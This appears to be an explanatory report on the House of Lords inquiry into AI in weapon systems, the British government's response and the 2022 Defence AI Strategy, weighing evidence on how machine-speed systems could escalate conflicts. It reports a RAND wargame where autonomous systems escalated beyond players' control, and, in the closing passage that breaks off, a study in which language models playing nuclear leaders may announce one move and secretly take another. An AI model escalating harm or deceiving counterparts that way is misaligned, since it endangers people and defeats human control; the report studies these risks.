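# AI escalation risk in weapon systems: the House of Lords inquiry and the British government's response

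## The inquiry, the documents and the terms

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, spent ten months studying the use of artificial intelligence in weapons. It published its findings on 1 December as *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*. The Committee warned, among other things, that such weapons could escalate a conflict, and it asked the government to lead an international effort to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The Defence Secretary presented the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* to Parliament in February 2024.

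Parliamentarians have not agreed on how much that reply conceded. UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* (2024), an official review of the year's committee work, says the government accepted most of the recommendations. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Committee, was less enthusiastic. When he opened the Lords debate on the subject on 19 April 2024, he said "Two cheers so far" after listing six points he welcomed, according to the parliamentary record republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2024).

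### What a special inquiry committee can do

The Lords has permanent committees with broad subjects and, in most years, four special inquiry committees, each set up for a single investigation. Members of the House propose the topics. For 2023 they made 20 proposals, and the Liaison Committee, which allocates the House's committee resources, picked four. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed the one on weapons. The Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) gave the weapons committee the remit "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems" and a deadline at the end of November 2023. It also advised all four committees to consider what they could feasibly achieve in ten months.

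A House of Lords select committee has wide formal powers to send for "persons, papers and records" under the *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, the House's handbook of procedure. Witnesses normally come voluntarily, and a formal summons is a last resort. However, a Lords committee can only invite members of the House of Commons, not compel them. This limit matters here because James Cartlidge, the defence procurement minister who corresponded with Lord Lisvane during the inquiry, was an MP.

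A Lords committee cannot compel ministers to follow its recommendations. The government has promised only to respond in writing, within two months if possible. The House of Lords Procedure Committee's *Private notice questions timing; Noting overdue Government responses to select committee reports* traces that promise to the Osmotherly Rules, which are guidance for departments and not law. A debate usually follows the response. In April 2024, Lord Lisvane moved only that the House "take note" of the report, wording that commits nobody to a policy.

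By then the Committee no longer existed, because a committee that the House appoints to report on one matter ceases to exist once it has reported. Its former members could criticise the response as individual peers but could not call ministers back to explain it. The Liaison Committee is responsible for follow-up, which can be slow. In 2018 an earlier Lords committee on AI recommended that Britain align its definition of autonomous weapons with other countries' definitions. The government did not do so, and the Liaison Committee later repeated the request. The government then adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", but still had no definition of an autonomous weapon.

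### The dates

The first two documents are the Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published together in June 2022. Much of the inquiry tested whether the ministry was living up to them. The House appointed the Committee on 31 January 2023, and according to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* the public call for evidence followed on 6 March. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* gives 23 November as the inquiry's closing date, a week before the report came out.

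The response was due at the start of February 2024, two months after 1 December. The UK Government published it on its website on 19 February, about two and a half weeks late. The delay matters little. In an answer carried in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), the Leader of the Lords counted 29 committee reports that the government had failed to answer on time since September 2024. It matters more that the response was written by Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which lost office in July 2024. Labour ministers have been responsible for what the ministry has done since.

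### Who sat on it and whom they heard

The Committee had thirteen members, several of whom had held senior defence posts. Lord Browne of Ladyton was Labour's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative, was a defence minister under Margaret Thatcher and John Major. Lord Houghton of Richmond was Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, from 2013 to 2016. Lord Lisvane had spent his career on the staff of the House of Commons and finished as its most senior official. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the 2018 inquiry into AI. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 29 June also lists the Bishop of Coventry, Baroness Doocey, and Lords Fairfax of Cameron, Grocott, Mitchell, Sarfraz and Triesman. The thirteenth member, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, appears in the transcript for 15 June.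 Two specialists advised the Committee, Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research.

Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence, complained that the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment and that some of them struggled with the technical concepts. The group may be partly right, but the committee's request for a ban on AI in one particular area did not come from a general dislike of AI in war. Lord Hamilton told the House in April 2024 that he had worried beforehand about a "Luddite" committee but had been wrong to worry. Lord Houghton, who declared advisory work for three companies with an interest in defence AI, said that Britain "would be mad" not to find ways to exploit the technology.

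The Committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, by Drone Wars UK's count. In *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, written for PoliticsHome while the inquiry was still running, Lord Lisvane described the witnesses as AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, people from industry, and retired soldiers and civil servants. Members also visited research establishments in Cambridge and Scotland. At the University of Strathclyde, doctoral students and young researchers showed them a redesigned autonomous weapon. Lord Houghton recalled the technical evidence as "extremely diverse in its views on risk and timescale", and said it left members with a lingering sense that they might be missing some decisive fact.

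### The terms

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including the use of nuclear weapons. Strategists classify it by intent. Escalation is deliberate when someone intends it, as when a state losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping. It is inadvertent when someone acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a threshold. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots, unaware that the enemy depends on the same radar for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act that started it, as when a software fault sends an armed drone over a border and into a barracks.

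These differences affect which remedy would work. A rule that a person must approve every strike might well stop the faulty drone, but it would not help in the radar case, because a person had already approved that strike. The official texts are imprecise about the distinction. The Committee wrote of "unintended increases in escalatory risk", which covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation, while the UK Government's reply referred only to "inadvertent military escalation".

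*Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms against one another. For example, if two states both have missile submarines that would survive any surprise attack, neither could disarm the other by striking first.

An *autonomous weapon system* (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Lord Hamilton gave the example of Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that sailors can fire by hand or leave to identify and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Navies have had Phalanx since around 1980, so a weapon can be autonomous in this sense without modern AI. The example also shows why people argue over the term. According to Lord Hamilton, when the Committee raised Phalanx with witnesses from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for international controls on autonomous weapons,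 they said their case did not apply to it.

Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Committee proposed defining "fully" autonomous systems as those that can identify, select and attack a target with lethal force once someone has switched them on, and "partially" autonomous systems as those with some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification or interception. The government declined to adopt either definition. It said it feared that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that such a ban could cover systems because of what they might do, regardless of the controls their users had placed on them.

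*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends its orders. It includes the satellite that spots a missile launch and the radio link that carries an order to a submarine. Lord Lisvane pointed out in the April debate that machine learning could help early-warning systems detect an attack, help analysts compare intelligence from several sources, and help protect the whole network against hackers. All of these uses would count as AI in NC3, though none would involve a machine launching a weapon.

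### Five grades for an answer

The Committee set out 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations. About a third only state a finding, and the rest ask the government to do something. The UK Government grouped them under four themes and often answered several requests in one passage, so agreement with one request can easily look like agreement with the others. A minister who "recognises" a problem has also not promised to act on it. The replies to the requests are therefore graded by what the ministry undertook to do and whether the Committee had asked for that. There are five grades, which the table illustrates with recommendations unrelated to escalation.

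| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The ministry undertakes to do what the Committee asked. | Training for people who operate AWS (recommendation 12). The ministry agreed, adding only that operators need less technical knowledge than engineers. |
| Accepted in part | The ministry undertakes some of it, or takes up the aim and leaves the action open. | More openness about the ministry's AI ethics panel (32). The ministry promised to publish minutes, membership and terms of reference. On an annual report it was "examining options". |
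| Existing policy restated | The ministry points to what it already does or has already said, and adds nothing. | A wider remit for the ethics panel (33). The ministry believed the remit already covered the subjects in question. |
| A different question answered | The reply deals with a neighbouring matter and leaves the request where it was. | Measuring AWS against weapons that humans operate (14). The ministry wrote mainly about how to get the best out of humans and machines working together. |
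| Rejected | The ministry says that it disagrees or will not act. | An official definition of AWS (5). |

Some replies have two grades because one sentence repeats a policy and the next moves to another subject. A reply with a low grade can still be reasonable. The ministry may have had good reason to reject a definition, and repeating a policy is a fair reply if the policy already does what the Committee wanted.

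The ministry's response on its ethics panel shows why repetition needs a separate grade from acceptance. The panel is a group of outside experts and officials who advise the ministry on AI. The Committee wanted the panel's remit to cover the use of AI in autonomous weapons and the practice of ethics in armed conflict. UK Parliament listed that request among those the government had accepted, but the ministry had not undertaken to change the remit. It said the existing wording, which includes "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks", was broad enough, though the Committee had evidently read it more narrowly. Grading this response as acceptance would treat agreement about wording as a change in what the panel does.

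The Committee found that, without published figures, nobody could judge whether Britain was spending a sensible amount on AI in defence or compare it with other countries. It asked for an annual figure in the ministry's existing series of statistical bulletins. The UK Government replied that it was committed to as much transparency as possible, "including through the publication of statistics", but called an authoritative total "extremely challenging" because AI is usually one component of a larger programme and its cost is not recorded separately in the accounts. It compared this to the difficulty of saying how much of a smartphone's price pays for the AI. The ministry was "exploring medium-term solutions", and in a later passage on procurement it added a plan to make AI a separate spending category.

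On its wording, the reply belongs under "accepted in part", though a quick reader could take it for a refusal. The ministry took up the aim and described a step that might help, but it named no bulletin and no year for a first figure. Without a date, nobody could later show that the ministry had broken its word. The smartphone comparison explains why an exact total is difficult, but the Committee had not asked for one, and the comparison does not explain why the ministry could not publish an estimate and state its limits.

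## What the 2022 Defence AI Strategy said about speed and stability

About eighteen months before the Committee's report, the UK Ministry of Defence warned in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) that reducing human involvement in military operations could "create spirals of violence and escalation". In the same document, it put faster decisions first among the benefits it wanted from AI.

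The ministry launched the strategy on 15 June 2022, less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The statement to Parliament (Hansard, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, 2022) said the purpose was to modernise the armed forces rapidly and secure Britain's "military edge". The strategy has four objectives, with a chapter on each: making the ministry ready for AI, adopting AI quickly and widely, supporting British AI companies and researchers, and shaping how AI develops worldwide. It describes speed as a benefit in the chapters about Britain's own forces, and as a cause of escalation only in the chapter about the rest of the world. A companion policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), explains how the ministry means to keep its AI lawful, safe and ethical.

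### Speed as an advantage

The 2022 Defence AI Strategy said that technologies such as drone swarms, high-speed weapons and advanced cyber-attacks were expected to "compress decision times dramatically", so that forces would often have to respond at machine speed, faster than a person could. If that is right, a country that still makes decisions at human speed may lose to one that decides faster. The UK Ministry of Defence listed four outcomes it wanted from AI. The first was "decision advantage", which it described as a higher tempo of operations through better-informed decisions and machine-speed responses to threats.

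The strategy describes a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2021, where soldiers from the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tested a machine-learning tool that processed data on terrain and surroundings. The ministry reported that the tool greatly reduced planning time compared with the human team and produced results of equal or higher quality. The tool only gave commanders information, but the ministry called the trial one of the first steps towards "machine-speed command and control".

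The ministry also wanted to speed up its own organisation. It told staff to be "prepared to tolerate increased risk" and to get new algorithms into service faster than Britain's adversaries, within hours in some cases, while making sure they were safe. In the chapter on adopting AI, it wrote that British forces would need to respond to threats at machine speed "without compromising our values", but it attached no similar condition about stability.

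In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence cited speed as a reason not to always require a person to supervise a weapon in real time. Its example was a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship might need defences that detect the missiles and open fire before any sailor could react. This example is strong because waiting for a person could mean losing the ship, and destroying an incoming missile is unlikely to provoke the side that fired it. The case for speed is weaker in an army headquarters, where commanders usually have more than a few seconds and a wrong decision could start an unnecessary attack.

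### Speed as a danger

The passages on stability are nearly all in chapter 5. The table gives each one with its page in the printed edition.

| Where | What the ministry feared | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 5, introduction (p. 51) | Destabilising new weapons, and accidents or misunderstandings involving AI | To be alert to them |
| 5.2, security and stability (p. 54) | Changes in the balance of power, and miscalculation because some uses of AI are new | Nothing beyond the subsections that follow |
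| 5.2.1, arms control (pp. 54–55) | The spread of military AI, especially to armed groups that are not states | Controls on hardware, components and data; work with other countries to prevent misuse |
| 5.2.3, confidence and risk (pp. 56–58) | Misunderstanding, miscalculation and "uncontrolled escalation" | Proposals for codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures; talks with potential adversaries |
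| 5.3, future policy (p. 58) | Extreme and even existential risks; disinformation that paralyses national decision-making | Wargames and studies with outside experts; lessons from finance |
| 5.3.1, deterrence (pp. 58–59) | AI in strategic systems undermining strategic stability, for example through "machine-speed escalation" | A study of AI's effects across cyber, space and nuclear matters; dialogue among states; human political control of British nuclear weapons |

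Section 5.2.3 gives the strategy's fullest account of how escalation might happen. The ministry expected more AI-enabled forces, which would operate faster and look much like ordinary ones but sometimes behave unexpectedly, whether because of deliberate orders, an unforeseen interaction between systems, a cyber-attack or a malfunction. An opponent could easily mistake one cause for another and treat a malfunction as an attack. The ministry therefore thought it might be crucial in a crisis to know whether a system was using AI and to what degree. It did not explain how one state would find this out about another's weapons.

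The ministry wanted to learn from industries, such as finance, that have "devised protocols to limit shocks" in fast and competitive conditions. Finance suggests one possible remedy, because stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far too quickly, which gives people time to work out what the computers are doing. Nobody can impose a halt on two hostile armed forces as an exchange can on its traders, so the codes of conduct in 5.2.3 would have to limit shocks by agreement.

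The strategy uses "arms control" narrowly. Section 5.2.1 mainly covers keeping sensitive technology away from others and using AI to check their compliance with existing rules. Elsewhere in the chapter, the ministry said it was open to codes of conduct, positive obligations and new reporting or verification mechanisms for autonomy in weapons. It proposed no limit on how fast, or in which roles, Britain would use AI, apart from the nuclear pledge and the requirements of law and ethics.

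The ministry also thought AI could make the world safer, because better modelling and better-informed leaders might reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. That is plausible, particularly where AI helps people understand a crisis without shortening the time they have to think about it. But the strategy contains no discussion of when the stabilising effect would outweigh the destabilising one.

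None of the promises in the table has a named official or a deadline of its own. The ministry came closest in 5.3, where it offered to help two central government bodies, the National Science and Technology Council and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, think about strategic implications. It was more exact about other matters, promising cloud computing for material classified Secret by the end of 2022 and for more sensitive material by 2024, and making a new Head of AI Profession responsible for the skills framework.

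Chapter 6, on implementation, adds little about escalation. Each part of the ministry had six months to respond formally to the strategy. The Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff would oversee an implementation plan setting out who was responsible for what, hold an annual stocktake and have the strategy refreshed after two years. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which handled AI policy, would lead that refresh. Its duties included "risk thresholds", which made it the natural unit to work on escalation, but the ministry did not give it that task in the strategy. The four immediate priorities were better data, a new Defence AI Centre, the approach in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and technology roadmaps.

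### Whose systems would cause the escalation

The ministry most readily blamed adversaries for the risks of military AI. In the strategy's opening chapter, it predicted that they would probably use AI in ways Britain would find unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. It listed "accelerated military operations" among the possible threats from them, although a higher tempo of operations was also the first thing it wanted from AI for Britain.

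The warnings in chapter 5 are broader. They refer to "autonomous platforms" and "AI-enabled force elements" without saying whose they are, so the danger seems to come from the technology or from the way rival forces interact. The UK Ministry of Defence also warned that some systems will malfunction, especially if safety standards slip "in the rush to field new battlefield capability". This warning could apply to the ministry's own call to adopt AI "at pace and scale", but the ministry did not make that connection, though it did say elsewhere that there must be no "race to the bottom".

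The 2022 Defence AI Strategy openly discussed other problems with British systems. They might be biased or unreliable, an enemy might hack them or corrupt their data, and unexpected results could have serious consequences for operations. But the strategy never considered that a British system might work exactly as intended, at the speed the ministry wanted, and still cause an opponent to escalate. A reader could infer this from chapter 5, but only by applying its general warning to Britain.

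The warning is also in tension with the threat that follows it. The ministry wrote that if an adversary used AI in an attack, Britain would consider how the AI was used, as well as the harm, when deciding how to respond. Irresponsible use would meet "an appropriate response". This threat may deter recklessness, but section 5.2.3 describes a world in which it is hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act, and a government that punishes irresponsible use would have to make that judgement quickly. The strategy offers no guidance on what to do when the cause is unclear.

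The ministry later described the strategy as narrower than it was. When the Committee asked for better protection of British systems against attack, the ministry replied in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that the strategy had highlighted the risks from adversaries who adopt military AI, and from nations and groups who misuse it. This is a fair description of the first chapter, but it leaves out the risk in chapter 5 that does not depend on misuse.

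### The five ethical principles

The ministry drew up its principles over 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and consulted more than 100 experts. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), their purpose was to guide how the armed forces and the defence sector adopt AI. They apply to everything from office software to weapons:

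- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life.
- Responsibility: it must be clear which humans answer for a system and how they control it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it, and its outputs, well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
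- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* does not contain the words "escalation", "miscalculation" or "strategic stability". Its principles mention speed once, under responsibility, where the UK Ministry of Defence observed that faster systems may complicate ideas of human control and accountability.

The principles nevertheless partly cover accidental escalation. A faulty drone that strays over a border would breach the reliability principle, and the explanation of the fourth principle refers to "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability". Engineers who took both principles seriously would probably prevent some such accidents.

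Inadvertent escalation is much harder to fit under the principles. Suppose an AI tool recommends bombing a radar that also gives the enemy its warning of nuclear attack. The tool has identified the radar correctly, the officer who approves the strike understands the tool and accepts responsibility, and the weapon hits its target. The strike satisfies every principle except perhaps the first, human-centricity, and the enemy may still conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Human-centricity requires attention to a "full range of effects" on people, which arguably includes nuclear war. But a principle read that broadly would cover almost any bad outcome, and it would not prompt a project team to ask how an enemy might interpret the strike.

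The document comes closest in a separate list of challenges, where the ministry noted that AI might influence "other systems beyond their intended effect". Those systems could include an opponent's, though the ministry did not say so.

The omission has a practical effect because the ministry based its later work on these principles, including the more detailed rules it issued in 2024, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) presents as the next step. A question missing from the principles would have to be added to those rules some other way. Still, it may be unreasonable to expect more from principles written for people who develop and operate equipment, since judging an enemy's likely reaction is traditionally a matter for commanders and ministers.

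### "Aspirational rather than operational"

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen and author of *AI and the Bomb*, gave evidence to the Committee on 15 June 2023, a year after the strategy's launch. Baroness Hodgson asked him for one recommendation to the government. According to the transcript, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), he called the two documents "commendable starts" but said the strategy read more like a review than a set of clear choices and priorities. He described it as "more of an aspirational rather than operational document".

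Johnson wanted practical guidance on using AI in NC3, covering safety measures and legal and ethical standards, and an explanation of how such use fitted with the nuclear pledge. He also asked for research on AI in nuclear weapon systems and in conventional weapons that could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. He wanted the research to lead to policies to prevent accidents and inadvertent escalation.

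His criticism is too harsh on the strategy as a whole. The chapters on skills, data and organisation contain many proposals that could be carried out and checked. The criticism fits chapter 5 much better, where the ministry mostly undertook to "champion", "promote" and "engage".

There are reasonable defences of writing a strategy this way. Codes of conduct need the consent of other governments, so the ministry could not sensibly promise one by a certain date. Much about nuclear command is secret, and Johnson himself told the Committee that it was difficult to speak candidly about it while relations between nuclear powers were so bad. A public statement of aims also gives outsiders a standard to judge a ministry by, and the Committee used the strategy in this way. In its summary for the public, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the Committee agreed in principle with the aim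 of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality".

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed the strategy's promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks". It had advised the ministry and commented on parts of earlier drafts, so the promise partly reflected its own suggestions. It also proposed further steps, including an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence.

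These defences do not cover the ministry's promise in chapter 5 to study how AI would affect cyber, space and nuclear matters together. The ministry could have begun that study without any other country's agreement. The findings might have had to stay secret, but it could still have named the official in charge and the year the work would finish.

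## The evidence on how machine speed could escalate a conflict

Lord Lisvane opened the Committee's session of 20 April 2023 by asking how autonomous weapons and other military AI would affect the speed of escalation. The witnesses had few real cases to draw on, so they reasoned from stock markets, the history of deterrence and one American wargame. Researchers have since run experiments in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis. Most of this evidence concerns how escalation could happen rather than how likely it is.

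### What automated trading suggests

Keith Dear, a managing director at the technology company Fujitsu, gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in a personal capacity. He had been an intelligence officer for 18 years and had advised the Prime Minister on science and technology. He said computers in finance now make trades in 0.004 seconds, too fast for anyone to check, so markets use "speed bumps", short delays meant to catch errors. Computers run these delays too, an arrangement Dear called "machines guarding machines". He predicted that armed forces would come to guard against escalation in the same way.

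The danger in his comparison is a flash crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 9 per cent in five minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the losses at about $1 trillion and says unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made the fall worse. Roughly, a program sells because the price is falling, its sale lowers the price again, and that prompts the next program to sell. Each program may be working as its owner intended. Some writers call the military version a "flash war", in which the programs would be firing weapons at each other.

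Dear expected the number of military flash crashes to stay "broadly flat", because the safeguards would change along with the weapons. He gave no figures for this, and his next answer gave a reason to doubt it. In finance, he said, a delay of one millisecond can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year against a competitor that has no delay. A regulator can force every firm to accept the delay, but there is no regulator who can do this in war. A state that builds delays into its weapons therefore risks being slower than an enemy that does not.

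A similar objection about trading halts had appeared in Foreign Policy five years earlier, in 2018. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, which is not possible with missile strikes.

### An illustrative exchange of fire

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that two rival navies each have an automated defence that detects an attack and fires back two seconds later at whatever launched it. One system fires by mistake. An officer needs ten minutes to work out what happened and order a halt.

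Each system returns fire two seconds after the other side's shot, so in the ten minutes before the officer has finished, the two systems send 300 replies, 150 from each side. Real ships would run out of missiles long before that. But the first three or four replies may kill sailors on both sides, and the officer would then be trying to stop a battle.

A built-in delay greatly reduces the number of replies. If both systems wait *d* seconds before their usual two-second response, they make 600 ÷ (2 + *d*) replies in ten minutes, rounded down.

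| Delay before each reply | Replies before the review ends |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 10 seconds, both sides | 50 |
| 1 minute, both sides | 9 |
| 1 minute, one side only | 18 or 19 |
| 5 minutes, both sides | 1 |
| 10 minutes, both sides | 0 |

The row in which only one side delays is relevant to Dear's objection. If the enemy's faster system only reacts, it has nothing to respond to until the slower system fires, so one navy can slow the whole exchange without the other's agreement.

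If the enemy is attacking on purpose, the same delay could be disastrous. A launcher that can fire every two seconds could fire 30 times during a one-minute pause. If a ship detected a missile 30 kilometres away travelling at one kilometre a second, the missile would arrive in 30 seconds, before a defence with a one-minute delay could respond. A navy would therefore want to delay firing back at the launcher but shoot down the missile immediately. Two systems that only shot down missiles would not escalate in this example, because an interceptor is not an attack that the other side would need to respond to.

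Sir Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, made a similar distinction between defence and attack when he gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 11 May. He described Iron Dome, the Israeli system that works out within seconds where incoming missiles will land and which of them to intercept. He said there is no room for a person in that process, and that it "works because it is defensive". He thought people must stay in control of decisions about what to attack.

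The line is harder to draw in other kinds of fighting, such as air-to-air combat, where a fighter aircraft that defends itself by shooting down another usually kills the pilot. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that military planners value speed in both air-to-air combat and air defence because human reactions might be too slow.

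The example also assumes that ten minutes of human attention will produce the right answer. Drone Wars' *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023), the campaign group's account of the inquiry's first session, warns that a weapon may act too fast for anyone to monitor it or step in. Slowing the weapon down would solve this problem only if the person could see what was happening. Breaking Defense (2024), reporting on a tabletop exercise about uncrewed fleets in the South China Sea, noted that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a person who intervenes between two interacting AI systems might sometimes make the escalation worse by adding another source of uncertainty.

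### Guessing what the enemy has delegated

James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe told the April session that the risk of escalation depends not only on speed but also on the safeguards around a system and how well each side understands the other. Governments have always had to guess how foreign leaders will react. Now they must also guess how those leaders use AI and how it changes the point at which they would escalate. The other side is making the same guesses, so the questions quickly become, in Black's word, "recursive". He added that much of the theory of deterrence dates from the Cold War, when there were two main rivals and people made the decisions.

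Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, described how this uncertainty could lead someone to attack. A commander might suspect that the enemy has set its weapons to fire automatically at the first sign of trouble. If so, whoever waits will lose the opening exchange. The commander cannot find out in time, so firing first may seem safer. The enemy's commander has the same worry and may reach the same conclusion, which gives each side a reason to "jump the gun", as Payne put it, even if neither wanted a war.

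This mechanism requires only a belief that the enemy has fast machines, whether or not it does. A navy that built a delay into its own weapons would therefore reduce the danger Payne described only if it told its opponents about the delay and persuaded them that it was real. That would be difficult, because a software update could remove the delay without outsiders noticing.

Lord Lisvane suggested that good intelligence about an opponent's AI might inhibit escalation, and Payne agreed that it could. Payne expected the public to hold machines to a higher safety standard than people, but thought rivalry between states would push armed forces towards lower standards than regulators set for driverless vehicles or medical robots.

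### The RAND wargame

Payne took his account of striking first from a RAND wargame. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause equally fast escalation. They had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care much. But people died in the game, and Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines had escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage.

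Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues published the full study through RAND in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A system that recognises an attack but not an offer to stop would keep fighting after both governments wanted to stop.

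The study and Payne's testimony do not quite match. Payne told the Committee that players had escalated because they could not tell how much the enemy had handed over to machines. In RAND's summary of the findings, the cause is speed. The summary also describes players changing the autonomy settings on their weapons to signal resolve, so in at least some cases they wanted the other side to know the settings. Both speed and uncertainty may have played a part in the same game. Slower weapons would help with the first, while the second calls for more openness about who or what is in control.

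The wargame is weak evidence of how often such escalation would happen. RAND called the study "exploratory" and recommended further games with other scenarios. A tabletop game uses no real autonomous weapons, so the behaviour of its machines depends on what the designers thought such machines would do. Still, the game produced a plausible sequence of events that its designers had not fully foreseen. That is a good reason to follow another of the study's recommendations and assess the escalatory potential of new systems before putting them into service.

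### Unpredictable weapons and unknown attackers

Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told the Committee on 30 March that military AI could introduce unpredictability at times of tension and lead to actions that were difficult to attribute. The 2022 strategy had already warned that a malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. If an unmarked, uncrewed boat rammed a patrol vessel at night, the government that owned the vessel might know neither whether the collision was deliberate nor who had sent the boat. It might retaliate before it found out, perhaps against the wrong country.

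Ovink doubted that testing could remove the problem. An adaptive system may not give the same result when engineers repeat a test. A battlefield will differ from the test site, and the system's behaviour may change again after deployment when its data or algorithms change. He said it was not clear that anyone had a proven method for testing such systems. That would make safeguards like Dear's harder to trust, since an AI that guards another AI also needs testing.

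He saw a similar difficulty in AI that only gives information. Faster analysis can help leaders understand a situation, but it can also shorten the time they have to decide. His office was especially worried about this where the states involved had nuclear weapons.

Some of these concerns have little to do with AI. Boulanin agreed that a state might take more risks if it thought others would struggle to identify its weapons, but he pointed out that this was true of robots in general. A boat steered by remote control from a hundred miles away is just as anonymous. The concern about testing is more specific to AI, and it applies to slow systems as well as fast ones.

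### Freedman's doubts

The Bishop of Coventry asked Freedman how to reduce the risk of escalation through speed. Freedman first questioned whether escalation should always be avoided. He gave the example of Ukraine, which stayed in the war by deliberately escalating, from preparing petrol bombs to acquiring weapons that could do real damage at long range.

He took inadvertent escalation seriously, but he was as concerned about bad information as about speed. People may not understand why a machine has recommended something. An enemy may also plant a convincing fake, such as a report of an atrocity, so that politicians under pressure deliberately escalate for a false reason. Their decision would still satisfy a rule requiring human approval.

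On the whole, though, Freedman thought that new technology had improved matters. Commanders used to be much more vulnerable to rumour and often had no idea what was happening. He recalled that in the 1991 Gulf War, an officer on a Royal Navy ship had to decide whether an object on the radar was a missile heading for an American ship or a civilian airliner. The officer judged correctly that it was a missile and attacked it, but could not explain how he knew. Investigators later found that the radar trace began at the shore, so the object could not have been an airliner flying in from farther away. Freedman thought that new technologies would make this sort of inference easier. If so, they could prevent a terrible mistake without anyone needing more time to decide.

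Black similarly argued that AI might help a government understand an adversary's strategic culture, and so predict how the adversary would interpret a particular move. Before anyone bombs a radar, for example, an analyst's AI tool might identify its second role in nuclear warning, which slower weapons would not do.

Freedman's rule of thumb was that AI does well with narrow problems and plenty of reliable information, and becomes more misleading as the problem gets wider or the information gets worse. Telling a missile from an airliner is a narrow problem, while working out whether a rival government is bluffing is a very wide one, with poor information that the rival may have falsified. The claim that AI provides better intelligence is therefore stronger for a radar operator than for a prime minister. Freedman also warned that when people trust a system because it usually works, its occasional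 mistakes can have larger consequences.

More broadly, he thought that AI does not create a different kind of problem from the confusion that armed forces have always faced. He did not expect people to let machines take offensive decisions on their own. That prediction may prove right, but it depends on governments restraining themselves, and Payne had given the Committee a reason why competition might weaken that restraint.

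### Language models in simulated crises

In 2023 Payne told the Committee that he had become less sure how differently machines and people would think about an opponent. A Stanford paper had reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, did well on tests of recognising another person's false beliefs. Almost three years later he published a much more direct test.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

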